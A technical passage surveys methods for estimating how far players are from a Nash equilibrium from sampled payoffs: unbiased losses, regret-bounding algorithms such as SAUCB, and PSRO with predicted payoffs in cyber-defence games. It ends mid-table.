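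Splitting also adds variance, since each half has fewer rounds. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes the usual remedy, swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the results. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, this reduces the typical error in the estimate of one player's gain from 0.20 to 0.18. The plug-in estimate has a typical error of 0.14, including its bias, so even in its worst case it is closer to the truth on a typical run. Splitting is preferable only if the direction of the error matters or if the analyst averages over many runs, which reduces the variance but not the bias.

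Van Hasselt suggests computing both estimates and trusting them more if they agree. He advises against averaging them, because either one can be nearly right while the other is far off.

Sample splitting is better at showing that a gap exists than at showing that it is small. It gives an unbiased estimate of the gain from one deviation, which cannot exceed the gain from the best deviation. An estimate several standard errors above zero is therefore strong evidence that the players are not at an equilibrium. An estimate near zero is much weaker evidence that they are, because the first half of the sample may have picked the wrong deviation. Showing that the gap is small requires an upper bound on the gain from every deviation, which takes the larger samples of the Hoeffding calculation.

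## Chicken and Blotto: a loss that can be estimated without bias

An analyst who measures one joint strategy can take thousands of samples, but an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium by lowering the gap needs a new estimate at every step and can use only a few samples for each. Such algorithms usually rely on stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of samples to estimate which direction will reduce the loss (the quantity to be minimised), then changes the strategies slightly in that direction. Random errors in different steps tend to cancel, but a bias does not, so a biased estimate leads the search towards the minimum of the wrong function. Gemp and colleagues proposed the first loss for approximate equilibria that can be estimated without bias from sampled play.

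Gemp and colleagues use sampling because of the size of the payoff table, which has n × mⁿ entries for n players with m actions each. In a Blotto game, each player divides a fixed number of units among several battlefields, and the largest force on a battlefield wins it. There are 66 ways to divide ten units among three battlefields, so with four players the table has 76 million entries. They ran the seven applicable methods from Gambit, a standard library of equilibrium solvers, on a four-player Blotto game. Only the method that checks every pure joint strategy found an equilibrium within an hour.

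### A bias that more samples do not remove

Taking the maximum separately for each sampled opponent action measures what the player could gain by knowing that action in advance. In the matching pennies example, the estimated gain at the equilibrium is therefore 1 per player instead of 0, however many samples the algorithm draws.

In gradient descent, the plug-in estimate's bias shrinks with a larger batch at each step, but not with more steps. With exact payoffs and a batch of 10 opponent coins per step, the estimated gain at the equilibrium averages 0.25 per player, and with 100 coins it averages 0.08.

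The game of Chicken shows what this does to a search. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. These are Gemp and colleagues' payoffs (row player's first), scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row swerves | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a mixed one, in which each swerves with probability 2/3. At the mixed equilibrium, each driver's expected payoff is 0.67. A driver who knew the other's move would go straight against a swerver for 1 and swerve otherwise for 0.5, which averages 0.83. Taking the maximum separately for each sample therefore gives an average estimated gap of 0.33, summed over both drivers, when the true gap is 0. If the row player swerves with probability 0.9 and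 the column player with probability 0.4, the true gap is 0.09 but the estimate averages 0.24. Minimising this estimate would therefore favour these strategies over the mixed equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues plot the estimate for all pairs of strategies in Chicken, and the mixed equilibrium does not appear as a minimum.

They find that every earlier loss has some step that rules out an unbiased estimate:

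| Loss | How it works | Obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest deviation gain, or Nash gap | Compares the best response with present play | A maximum over random quantities |
| Squared positive gains | Squares the gain from each action, counting losses as zero | The cut-off at zero is also a maximum |
| Gain from one gradient step | Replaces the best response with a small improvement, then moves the result back to valid probabilities | Moving back is not a linear operation |
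| Loss with a penalty | Allows invalid probabilities but penalises them | Nobody can draw actions from invalid probabilities |

The maximum makes the gap harder to minimise even when all payoffs are known, because it creates kinks where the best action changes. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still gives this as the reason gradient methods have difficulty minimising exploitability directly.

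### From tied actions to an unbiased estimate

If a player uses every action at an equilibrium, all of those actions have the same expected payoff. Gemp and colleagues' loss measures how far the actions are from being tied:

1. For each player, list the expected payoff of every action against the others' current strategies. This list is the gradient of the player's expected payoff with respect to the player's own probabilities.
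2. Subtract the mean of the list from every entry.
3. Square the entries and add them up, which gives the squared norm of the list.
4. Multiply by a positive weight for that player, and add up the results for all players.

Writing vₖ for player k's list, v̄ₖ for its mean and ηₖ for the weight, the loss is

L = Σₖ ηₖ ‖vₖ − v̄ₖ‖².

In the earlier matching pennies example, the row player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.7. The row player's list is (0.4, −0.4) and the column player's is (−0.2, 0.2). Each list already has mean zero. With weights of 1, the loss is 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40.

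The loss is closely related to the Nash gap. Gemp and colleagues prove that it equals the sum of what the players would gain if each took one step of size ηₖ along the list from step 2 instead of switching to a best response. The formula allows a step to make a probability negative, so the result doesn't have to be moved back to valid probabilities. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it introduces no bias.

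Squaring introduces bias because the average of a square is generally larger than the square of the average. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, one sampled opponent coin gives a list of (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The squares sum to 2 in both cases, although the true loss is 0. The remedy is to sample two independent coins, multiply the two lists entry by entry, and add the products. The result is 2 if the coins agree and −2 if they differ, which averages 0 at the equilibrium. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7, the coins agree 58% of the time and the average is 2 × 0.58 − 2 × 0.42 = 0.32, which is the row player's correct share of the loss.

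The general proof uses the fact that the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Each sampled list, with its mean subtracted, is correct on average, so the sum of the products is, on average, the true squared norm. The estimate remains unbiased with noisy payoffs if the noise in the two samples is independent. A single estimate can be negative even though the loss is never negative.

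The loss also limits how much anyone can gain by deviating. A player's gain from changing strategy is the change in each action's probability times that action's entry in the list from step 2, summed over the actions. The change between two mixed strategies has a length of at most √2, so the gain is at most √2 times the norm of the list. Combining the n players gives

largest deviation gain ≤ √(2n/η) × √L,

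where η is the smallest of the weights. The proof first replaces the largest gain with the sum of all gains, so the right side is also an upper bound on the Nash gap. In the example it is 1.26, about twice the true gap of 0.60.

### Pure equilibria and the entropy term

A player's term in the loss depends only on what the other players do, so it measures how much the player's choice matters, regardless of whether the player is choosing well. The loss works for equilibria in which everyone uses every action, but at a pure equilibrium the unused actions are usually worse than the chosen one, so the loss is positive.

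In the prisoner's dilemma, with Gemp and colleagues' payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, defecting always earns 1/3 more than cooperating. The loss is therefore 1/9 at every joint strategy, including mutual defection, the only equilibrium. Gradient descent can't make progress because the gradient is zero everywhere. At mutual defection, the bound on the gap is 0.67, although the true gap is 0.

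In Chicken, the loss and the gap with a separate maximum for each sample fail in opposite places:

| Probability of swerving (row, column) | True gap | Gap with a separate maximum per sample | Loss | Bound from the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3, 2/3 (mixed equilibrium) | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 (pure equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.9, 0.4 (no equilibrium) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

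To include pure equilibria, Gemp and colleagues add a bonus to each player's payoff, equal to a "temperature" τ times the entropy of the player's strategy. Entropy, −Σ x ln x over the player's probabilities x, is largest when the player mixes evenly. With the bonus, every equilibrium gives every action some probability, and each player's actions are tied once the bonus is counted. The algorithm can compute the bonus exactly from the players' probabilities, so the estimate of the loss remains unbiased.

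The price is a second term in the bound, since an equilibrium of the game with the bonus is only an approximate equilibrium of the original game:

largest deviation gain ≤ τ × ln(m₁ × … × mₙ) + √(2n/η) × √L

where mₖ is player k's number of actions and L now includes the bonus. In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 0.1, the loss is zero when both players cooperate about 3.4% of the time. The true gap there is 0.023 and the bound is 0.14. The extra term becomes a problem in large games. For four players with 66 actions each, the logarithm is 16.8, so a temperature of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.68. No gain can exceed 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is useless unless τ is below 0.06.

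A lower temperature makes the loss harder to minimise. Gemp and colleagues' upper limit on the loss's steepness contains the factor e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at τ = 0.05. In their plots of Chicken, the pure equilibria become minima only once the temperature is slightly above zero.

### Few queries but noisy estimates

Each estimate of the loss needs two independent lists per player. The algorithm can fill them using either kind of direct query described earlier, by trying all of a player's actions or by trying one at random and scaling up its payoff.

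| How the algorithm fills the lists | Payoff queries per estimate | Four players, 66 actions each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly, from the whole table | n × m₁ × … × mₙ | 76 million |
| All of a player's actions against sampled opponents | 2 × total number of actions | 528 |
| One random action per list | 2n | 8 |

The version that uses the fewest sampled payoffs, one per list, is extremely noisy. Suppose a player has 66 actions that all have a payoff of exactly 1, so that player's share of the loss is 0. Each list has a single entry of 66 at a random position and zeros elsewhere. After subtracting each list's mean and taking the dot product, the estimate is 4,290 if the two positions coincide, which happens once in 66 times on average, and −66 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about 530, while a player's share of the loss can be at most 16.5 with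 a weight of 1. Reducing the standard error to 1 requires averaging about 280,000 estimates.

The square root in the bound makes this worse near an equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues average T separate estimates, so the error in the estimated loss is proportional to 1/√T. If the true loss is close to zero, the resulting bound on the gap shrinks only as the fourth root of T, and halving it takes sixteen times as many estimates. Averaging many sampled lists before multiplying them is more efficient near an equilibrium. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, averaging 100 separate products for one player gives a standard error of 0.2, while multiplying two lists that each average 100 coins gives 0.02.

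Although the estimate of L is unbiased, taking its square root also introduces bias, and a negative estimate has no real square root. The method is therefore better suited to guiding a search than to measuring the gap of the strategies the search finds.

### Gradient descent and a global search

Gemp and colleagues tested stochastic gradient descent, without the entropy bonus, on four games:

- a modified version of Shapley's game, with two players and three actions each, in which the row player wants to match the column player and the column player wants to be one action ahead;
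- D7, a game with six players and five actions each from the GAMUT collection of test games;
- Blotto with four players and 66 actions each;
- Blotto with three players and 286 actions each.

They compared gradient descent with regret matching and follow-the-regularised-leader, two widely used learning methods, and with an earlier sampling method by Gemp and different colleagues. Gradient descent was competitive overall and did particularly well on Shapley's game. In Blotto it reached low but nonzero exploitability. These results are for the best settings in a search over learning rates from 0.001 to 100 and several ways of keeping the probabilities valid, so a user without time to tune the method might do worse.

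Convexity explains the result on Shapley's game. With two players and no entropy bonus, a player's expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the loss is convex and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If some equilibrium uses every action, the method finds one in polynomial time. The same is true with more players if each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from two-player games. Gemp and colleagues call the existence of an equilibrium that uses every action a "relatively mild" condition, but they cite a result that only a quarter of two-player, two-action games satisfy it.

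With more players, the loss generally has saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Gradient descent slows down near them. Gemp and colleagues confirmed that Blotto's loss has saddle points by examining its curvature after a run with exact expected payoffs, so sampling noise was not responsible. The missing entropy bonus may also have contributed. Putting all ten units on one battlefield can win only that battlefield, so an equilibrium probably leaves some actions unused, and the loss at that equilibrium would then be positive.

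Local minima could be a more serious problem, since gradient descent can get stuck at one. Gemp and colleagues took several larger games and built small ones from six randomly chosen deterministic policies per player. They then searched the small games for points where the slope of the loss was zero, and found that local minima were less common where exploitability was high. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out a poor local minimum in any particular game.

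They also tried a global search, which divides the space of strategies into cells and samples more often from the promising ones. They tested it on an artificial game with seven identical players and two actions. Because they looked only for equilibria in which all players use the same strategy, the search had a single unknown, the probability of the first action. The true exploitability dips at five points, which are potential equilibria. The bound from the loss dips at all five with the entropy bonus, but without it misses the pure equilibrium at one end. Each evaluation of the loss used only ten samples, and the search repeated evaluations where more precision was useful.

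Gemp and colleagues prove that, under additional conditions on the game, this kind of search approaches an equilibrium at a polynomial rate. The guarantee applies to a candidate drawn at random from those the search has tried. The rate is much slower for larger games. If each player has two actions, halving the part of the bound that shrinks with more evaluations takes 256 times as many evaluations for two players and about 260,000 times as many for seven, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The artificial game was manageable because symmetry reduced it to one unknown.

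### Estimating only the slope

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games*, attribute the slow convergence of Gemp and colleagues' method to its high variance and propose a replacement, the Nash Advantage Loss. According to Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)* (2025), which describes the same work, the main idea is that gradient descent uses only the slope of a loss, not its value, so only the slope needs an unbiased estimate.

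Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, give the formula. For each action, the slope is

baseline − expected payoff of the action

where the payoff includes the entropy bonus and the baseline is the average of the player's expected payoffs under any chosen reference strategy. A step against this slope moves probability towards actions that earn more than the baseline. The slope is zero for every action only if all the actions are tied, which is the same condition as before. But payoffs now enter once instead of being squared, so one sampled list is enough and there is no product of two noisy lists. In the example with 66 actions, the factor of 66 enters once instead of twice.

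To get this slope, the algorithm multiplies each action's probability by the difference between the baseline and the expected payoff, treating that difference as a constant, and adds up the results. The sum does not measure distance from equilibrium, since it is zero everywhere when the reference strategy is the player's own current strategy. The method also amounts to every player improving their own payoff at the same time. In matching pennies without an entropy bonus, such steps circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it, so the search may never reach the point where the slope is zero.

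Meng and colleagues report that their loss reduces the variance of the estimated loss by several orders of magnitude, and Nanjing University reports a reduction of up to six orders of magnitude in some large games. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two losses measure different things. Convergence speed is better evidence. Meng and colleagues found that their method converged significantly faster than the alternatives in games including Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and Liar's Dice.

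Zhuang and colleagues applied the Nash Advantage Loss to security games on road networks, where an attacker chooses a route to a target and defenders choose which roads to guard. On a map with 64 junctions, raising the maximum route length from 8 to 10 increased the attacker's options from 1,955 to 20,029. Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose the route one junction at a time, so that a route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. They prove that this leaves the points of zero slope unchanged.

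On the 64-junction maps, the step-by-step version reached duality gaps similar to those of the original Nash Advantage Loss but converged faster. With the same number of samples, both did much better than policy-space response oracles, a method from Lanctot and colleagues' 2017 paper that repeatedly trains approximate best responses. The step-by-step version also depended on a change to the sampling, in which the algorithm draws an action, sets it aside, and draws a different one to learn from. Without this change, the search got stuck at a worse solution in a game with 513 routes and 22,500 ways to place two defenders.

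A map with 10,000 junctions had too many routes to list. The original Nash Advantage Loss failed on it, but the step-by-step version still outperformed policy-space response oracles. Zhuang and colleagues used the duality gap as their main measure only on the smaller maps, where they could list every action and so find exact best responses.

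## A stock-market simulator: bounding the gap of one strategy

After a search finds a promising joint strategy, someone still has to measure its gap, and in some games each sample takes a lot of computation. Researchers who study stock markets or computer security often write a simulator, run it to estimate the payoffs of a limited set of strategies, and compute an approximate equilibrium from the estimates. They call this empirical game-theoretic analysis. In *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020) object that such studies often don't report how good the equilibrium is, or use ad hoc methods to estimate it. They want to use as few simulator calls as possible to find an interval of a chosen width W that contains the largest deviation gain with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

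The method is described for symmetric games, in which all n players have the same K actions and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. An action can be a whole trading strategy. Everyone uses the same mixed strategy, so everyone has the same deviation gain, and the Nash gap is n times that gain. An interval of width W for the gain therefore gives an interval of width nW for the gap. In asymmetric games, the analyst repeats the procedure for each player. Each sample is a direct query of one action against the other players' mixed strategy.

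### Bounding the gain without finding the best deviation

Finding the best action before measuring how much a player would gain by switching to it can waste many samples. Suppose two actions have deviation gains of 0.100 and 0.099. An interval from 0.08 to 0.12 is correct whichever action is better, so the analyst doesn't need to know which one is. The number of samples needed to tell two payoffs apart grows with the inverse square of their difference, so detecting a difference of 0.001 takes 2,500 times as many samples as detecting one of 0.05.

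If the actions are exactly tied, no number of samples will show which is better. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016), which studies how to find the best of several noisy options, avoids this case by assuming one option is strictly best. That assumption fails at any equilibrium where players mix, so the best deviation is hardest to find for the strategies analysts most want to check.

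### How the algorithm chooses what to sample

Jecmen and colleagues call their algorithm SAUCB, for Super-Arm UCB. In the literature on slot-machine problems, an "arm" is an option to sample and UCB stands for upper confidence bound. Here each action is an arm, and each deviation is a "super-arm" because its gain depends on the payoffs of several actions. If the players choose action k with probability pₖ and its expected payoff is μₖ, the gain from switching to action i is

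(1 − pᵢ)μᵢ − Σ pₖμₖ

where the sum covers all actions except i. Writing cₖ for the size of the weight on action k's payoff and Tₖ for the number of times the algorithm has sampled it, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for the estimated gain:

Bᵢ = √(2g² ln(1/δ) × Σ cₖ²/Tₖ).

Here the sum includes i, g² limits how noisy the payoffs are (1/4 is enough if they lie between 0 and 1), and δ is the probability that the estimate misses by more than Bᵢ in one direction.

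The algorithm samples every action once and then repeats these steps:

1. Add the margin of error to each deviation's estimated gain, and pick the deviation with the highest total.
2. Among the payoffs that enter this deviation's gain, sample the one that would shrink the margin fastest.
3. Update the estimates and again find the deviation with the highest total. If its interval, from the estimated gain minus the margin to the gain plus the margin, is no wider than W, stop and report it.

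If every deviation's interval contains its true gain, the reported interval contains the largest true gain, even when the algorithm picks a deviation with a smaller gain. The algorithm picks the deviation with the highest upper limit, so no true gain can exceed that limit. The lower limit is no higher than the picked deviation's true gain, which cannot exceed the largest gain.

For step 2, the algorithm uses the derivative of Bᵢ with respect to each Tₖ, whose size is proportional to cₖ²/Tₖ², so it samples the action with the highest ratio of weight to sample count. While it keeps picking the same deviation, the sample counts become proportional to the weights. The deviation's own payoff has weight 1 − pᵢ and the other weights add up to 1 − pᵢ, so half of the samples go to the new action and half to the strategy it would replace.

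A simpler method would estimate the best action's payoff and the present payoff separately, each with an interval of width W/2. Jecmen and colleagues show that the number of samples this method needs grows at the same rate as SAUCB's, but the method needs many more samples in practice, because samples that improve one estimate may not improve the other.

### How many samples it takes

Let Δₖ be the difference between the best action's expected payoff and action k's. Jecmen and colleagues prove that SAUCB samples each action other than the best at most about

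16g² ln(1/δ) × max( pₖ/W², (1 − pₖ)/max(W, Δₖ)² )

times. The best action has a similar limit. A method that had to identify the best action would have Δₖ² alone in the denominator, and the number of samples would explode as Δₖ approached zero. Here W replaces Δₖ whenever Δₖ is smaller, so near-ties cost no more than differences of size W. In the worst case, the total grows in proportion to K ln(1/δ)/W².

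For example, with 20 actions, payoffs of 0 or 1, W = 0.05 and a 95% guarantee, Jecmen and colleagues' formula gives a δ of about two in a billion, because it allows for errors in every deviation at every step. In one of their tests, the two best actions have expected payoffs of 0.50 and 0.48, and the limit is about 152,000 samples. The limit would be the same for payoffs of 0.5000 and 0.4999.

The guarantee accounts for most of these samples. An analyst who knew the best deviation in advance and divided the samples ideally could get an ordinary 95% interval of the same width from about 3,900 samples. With SAUCB's margin of error, the same analyst would need about 41,000.

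### Tests on 20 actions

Jecmen and colleagues tried SAUCB on three artificial problems with 20 actions each and averaged the results over 100 runs. Payoffs were 0 or 1, W was 0.05, and the allowed probability of error was 5%. The true gains below follow from the expected payoffs and the strategies.

| Test | Expected payoffs | Mixed strategy | Largest true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 once, 0.42 five times, 0.38 fourteen times | 5% on every action | 0.104 |
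| B | 0.50, 0.48, and 0.37 eighteen times | 20% on the best action, none on the second best, 80% on four others | 0.104 |
| C | Same as B | None on the best action, 20% on the second best, 80% on four others | 0.108 |

They compared SAUCB with four other methods:

- uniform sampling of all actions;
- UAS, which picks a deviation as SAUCB does but samples all the payoffs that enter it equally often;
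- COCI, an earlier algorithm by Huang and colleagues that tries to identify the best weighted combination;
- Modified SE, which estimates the best payoff and the present payoff separately.

SAUCB had the narrowest interval at every sample size in all three tests. It also needed the fewest samples for an interval of width W around its estimate to contain the true gain in every run. COCI and Modified SE did poorly, even though all the methods could use Hoeffding bounds. UAS matched uniform sampling in test A and came close to SAUCB in tests B and C.

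The weights explain most of this pattern. The next table shows how many samples each way of dividing them would need to narrow the best deviation's interval to 0.05. These counts use SAUCB's margin of error and exclude samples spent on other deviations.

| Test | In proportion to the weights | Equally among the payoffs involved | Equally among all 20 actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 58,000 | 305,000 | 305,000 |
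| B | 41,000 | 67,000 | 270,000 |
| C | 64,000 | 119,000 | 398,000 |

In test A, the strategy uses every action, so every payoff affects every deviation's gain and UAS cannot skip any. In tests B and C, UAS can ignore at least 14 actions while it examines the best deviation, which accounts for most of the saving.

### When the data decide what to sample

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the analyst fixes the number of samples in advance. If sampling continues or stops depending on earlier results, even a simple average can be biased. Suppose a fair coin pays 1 or −1, and the analyst tosses it a second time only if the first toss pays 1. The average payoff is then −1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is −0.25, although the true mean is 0. SAUCB does something similar when it takes fewer samples of actions whose first payoffs happen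 to be low.

The tiny δ is meant to deal with this by allowing for an error in either direction, for each deviation, at each step up to the maximum number of steps. But SAUCB also uses the payoffs to decide how the samples at each step are divided among the actions, and there are far more possible divisions than steps. Counting one possible error per step does not obviously cover them all. The synthetic tests suggest that this matters little in practice.

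Jecmen and colleagues also tried a variant, lil-SAUCB, with a bound that holds at all sample sizes at once. It needed many more samples than the Hoeffding version, which they preferred. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the stronger guarantee, because lil-SAUCB also adds up the margins of error for the separate payoffs. Adding them assumes that every error is in the worst direction, whereas SAUCB's formula allows for errors that partly cancel. With the weights from test A, adding the margins makes the interval about 3.5 times as wide, even if both versions use equally tight bounds for single payoffs. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) also uses a bound that holds at all sample sizes because its algorithm, like SAUCB, chooses what to simulate next from earlier results.

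An older approach has no formal guarantee. Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman (2014), in *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games*, randomly resample the observed payoffs with replacement to create many alternative payoff tables. They compute the strategy's largest deviation gain in each table and take the 95th percentile as an upper limit. In one of their procedures, sampling continues until the interval lies entirely above or entirely below a chosen threshold. They warn that bootstrap theory assumes a fixed sample, so they tested the method with data-dependent stopping. The 95% limits usually held about as often as they should, but in some settings where sampling tended to stop at the first opportunity, they held only 89% or 90% of the time.

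Bootstrap intervals can be far narrower than guaranteed ones. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a small auction game with 20 samples for each joint action. A standard bound guarantees that each payoff is accurate to within 5.63, so a deviation gain could be off by up to 11.3. The bootstrap gave a 95% limit of 0.72 on the gain from deviating from the computed equilibrium, and the true gain was 0.01.

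### A market with its extremes cut off

For a realistic test, Jecmen and colleagues used a stock-market simulator from a 2018 study of market manipulation by Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman. They took the equilibria that study reported for two market settings and asked for a 95% confidence interval of width 0.1. Each run took about six hours, mostly because the simulator was slow. SAUCB reached the required width with fewer samples than uniform sampling or UAS in both settings. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests because they ran each method only once per setting.

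SAUCB requires a value for g², which was unknown for the simulated market. Dividing payoffs by their full range would have put them between 0 and 1, but a few were so extreme that nearly all the others would have become almost identical. Jecmen and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 payoffs in advance and found the 25th and 75th percentiles. During the test, they set payoffs below the 25th percentile to 0 and those above the 75th to 1, and scaled the rest to between 0 and 1.

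This changes the game, because cutting off the extremes, unlike rescaling all payoffs, can change which strategies the players prefer. Suppose there are three trading strategies, whose payoffs don't depend on what anyone else does:

| Strategy | Payoffs | True average | Average after clamping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Always 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Steady | 5 with probability 0.95, −1,000 otherwise | −45.25 | 0.95 |
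| Lottery | −5 with probability 0.95, 1,000 otherwise | 45.25 | 0.05 |

If the advance sample covers the three strategies equally, its 25th and 75th percentiles are −5 and 5. After clamping, a loss of 1,000 counts the same as a loss of 5. Steady is then the best strategy in the clamped game, so the gap there is zero when everyone plays it. In the true game, each player could gain 90.50 by switching to the lottery. A correct interval for the clamped game's gap would contain 0 and give no information about that gain.

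The market strategies may be nowhere near this bad, but half the payoffs in the advance sample lay outside the two percentiles, so clamping affected far more than a few outliers. The earlier study's equilibria were for the original payoffs, so the intervals don't certify them. The comparison between sampling methods is still fair, because all of them were tested on the same clamped payoffs.

Using the full range would have kept the interval valid but required far more samples. If the full range were 100 times as wide as the middle half, an interval with the same width in money would need a W 100 times smaller on the rescaled payoffs, and so about 10,000 times as many samples. The bootstrap doesn't need a known range, but Areyan Viqueria and colleagues note that it can be too optimistic when payoffs are skewed or include outliers. For instance, 20 samples of the lottery have a 36% chance of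 missing the large payoff, and if they do, resampling them cannot produce it.

### What later work has added

Bounds that use the variance let analysts keep the outliers. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, use a version of Bennett's inequality, in which the payoff range affects only a term that shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows. They recommend it when analysts know the range only loosely or extreme payoffs are possible but rare. For payoffs with a range of 100 and a known variance of 1, Bennett's inequality requires nearly 600 times fewer samples than Hoeffding's to reach an error of 0.1, by the standard formulas. The saving would be smaller for the lottery, because its rare large payoff also makes the variance large. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of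 Simulation-Based Games* refines the method by giving each payoff a bound based on its own estimated variance. Analysts still have to supply a range, but they don't need to know the variances beforehand.

Another remedy is to adjust the sampled payoffs for a known source of noise. The 2024 survey describes a supply-chain game in which each sample took seven hours of computing time and much of the noise came from random consumer demand. The analysts estimated how demand affected payoffs, then corrected for unusually high or low demand in the simulations. This reduced the number of simulations needed by up to half. Unlike clamping, this correction doesn't change the game's expected payoffs, provided the analyst knows the average demand.

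SAUCB checks one given strategy, whereas most later work tries to estimate a whole game's equilibria. To save samples, Areyan Viqueira and colleagues stop sampling a player's payoff for a joint action once another action is clearly better for that player. Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald found a mistake in this method's guarantee in *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022). In their counterexample, a player has two actions with payoffs of 2 and 1, and the target error for each payoff is 0.2. The algorithm stops sampling the worse action when its estimate is still 1.45, and later estimates the better one at 1.8. The worse action then appears to be only 0.35 below the best, which is close enough to count as an approximate equilibrium. Under the guarantee, the true difference should be at most 0.8, but it is actually 1.

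The problem is that the abandoned payoff keeps its early, inaccurate estimate while the others improve. Mishra and colleagues repair the guarantee by requiring stronger evidence before the algorithm abandons a payoff. They also give a version that works for mixed strategies, which the original rule did not cover. In some experiments, their algorithms needed up to 50% fewer simulator calls than a method that stops sampling a payoff only when its estimate is accurate enough.

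SAUCB also assumes that the analyst can list all K actions. In a game with many moves, a strategy specifies what to do in every situation, so the list can be too long to write out. In *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) show how to bound exploitability with high probability in such games, using a simulator that can only play them from start to finish. Their experiments produced useful bounds after exploring only a small fraction of the possible sequences of moves.

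## Cyber-defence simulators: bounding the gap when most payoffs are unmeasured

In the stock-market tests, the analyst already had the strategy whose gap they wanted to bound. In computer security, analysts often need a slow simulator both to find an equilibrium and to check it. A defender's policy is a complete plan for protecting a network, and an attacker's policy is a complete plan for getting into it. The only way to find out how two policies fare against each other is to run the simulated network under both many times. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only some pairs of policies and predict the payoffs of the rest. They then bound how much either player could gain by deviating from the equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. They scale payoffs to between 0 and 1 and report the larger of the two players'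 deviation gains, so the Nash gap is at most twice their figures.

### Growing pools of policies

A network has far too many possible policies to list. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method from Lanctot and colleagues' 2017 paper, therefore starts with a small pool of policies for each player and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the payoffs of every pair of policies in the current pools.
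2. Compute an equilibrium of the resulting table, which is called the restricted game.
3. For each player, train a new policy to do well against the opponent's equilibrium mix, usually by reinforcement learning, and add it to the pool.

The loop stops when the new policies no longer improve on the mix. PSRO generalises double oracle, an older method in which each new policy is an exact best response to an exact equilibrium of the restricted game. Lanctot and colleagues also allow other ways of mixing the pool, because a response to one equilibrium can do poorly against other strategies.

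When two pools grow from k policies each to k + 1, the table gains 2k + 1 new pairs, so the total number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, found that filling in the table took more computing time than training the policies. In their example, with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 simulations per joint choice, adding the tenth policies requires 3.4 million simulations, while training one best response takes about 10,000. Most of this imbalance comes from the number of players. With two players, adding the tenth policies requires 19,000 simulations, about as many as training two best responses. But the table's share of the simulations keeps growing with the pools, and at 100 policies each, the table requires 199,000 new simulations per round.

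### Which payoff errors matter

An equilibrium of an estimated payoff table is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true game, where τ is the largest payoff error in the table. This is the standard guarantee, given by Tuyls and colleagues in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows that if the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium of the table, its remaining deviation gain must be added to the 2τ bound.

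This bound is of little use when most payoffs are predictions, because a single bad prediction makes τ large. Lanier and colleagues sharpen it by keeping track of how often the opponent plays each policy. Let the defender choose row i with probability pᵢ and the attacker choose column j with probability qⱼ, and let Eᵢⱼ be the defender's estimated payoff minus the true one. The estimate overstates the expected payoff of row i by Σⱼ qⱼEᵢⱼ, and that of the defender's present mix by Σₖ pₖ Σⱼ qⱼEₖⱼ. At an equilibrium of the estimated table, no row appears better than the present mix. The defender's true gain from switching to row i is therefore at most

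Σₖ pₖ Σⱼ qⱼEₖⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼEᵢⱼ.

The largest of these values over all rows is the signed bound. Only two kinds of error can make it positive: overrating the policies in use and underrating an alternative. Ignoring the signs gives a simpler bound,

2 × max over i of Σⱼ qⱼ|Eᵢⱼ|,

which is twice the largest average error in any row, weighted by the attacker's probabilities. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so this is never more than 2τ. The attacker's bounds follow in the same way from the attacker's payoffs and the defender's probabilities.

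In this invented example, each cell shows the defender's estimated payoff, with the true payoff in brackets. The attacker gets 1 minus the defender's payoff.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d₁ | 0.80 (0.76) | 0.20 (0.20) | 0.90 (0.90) |
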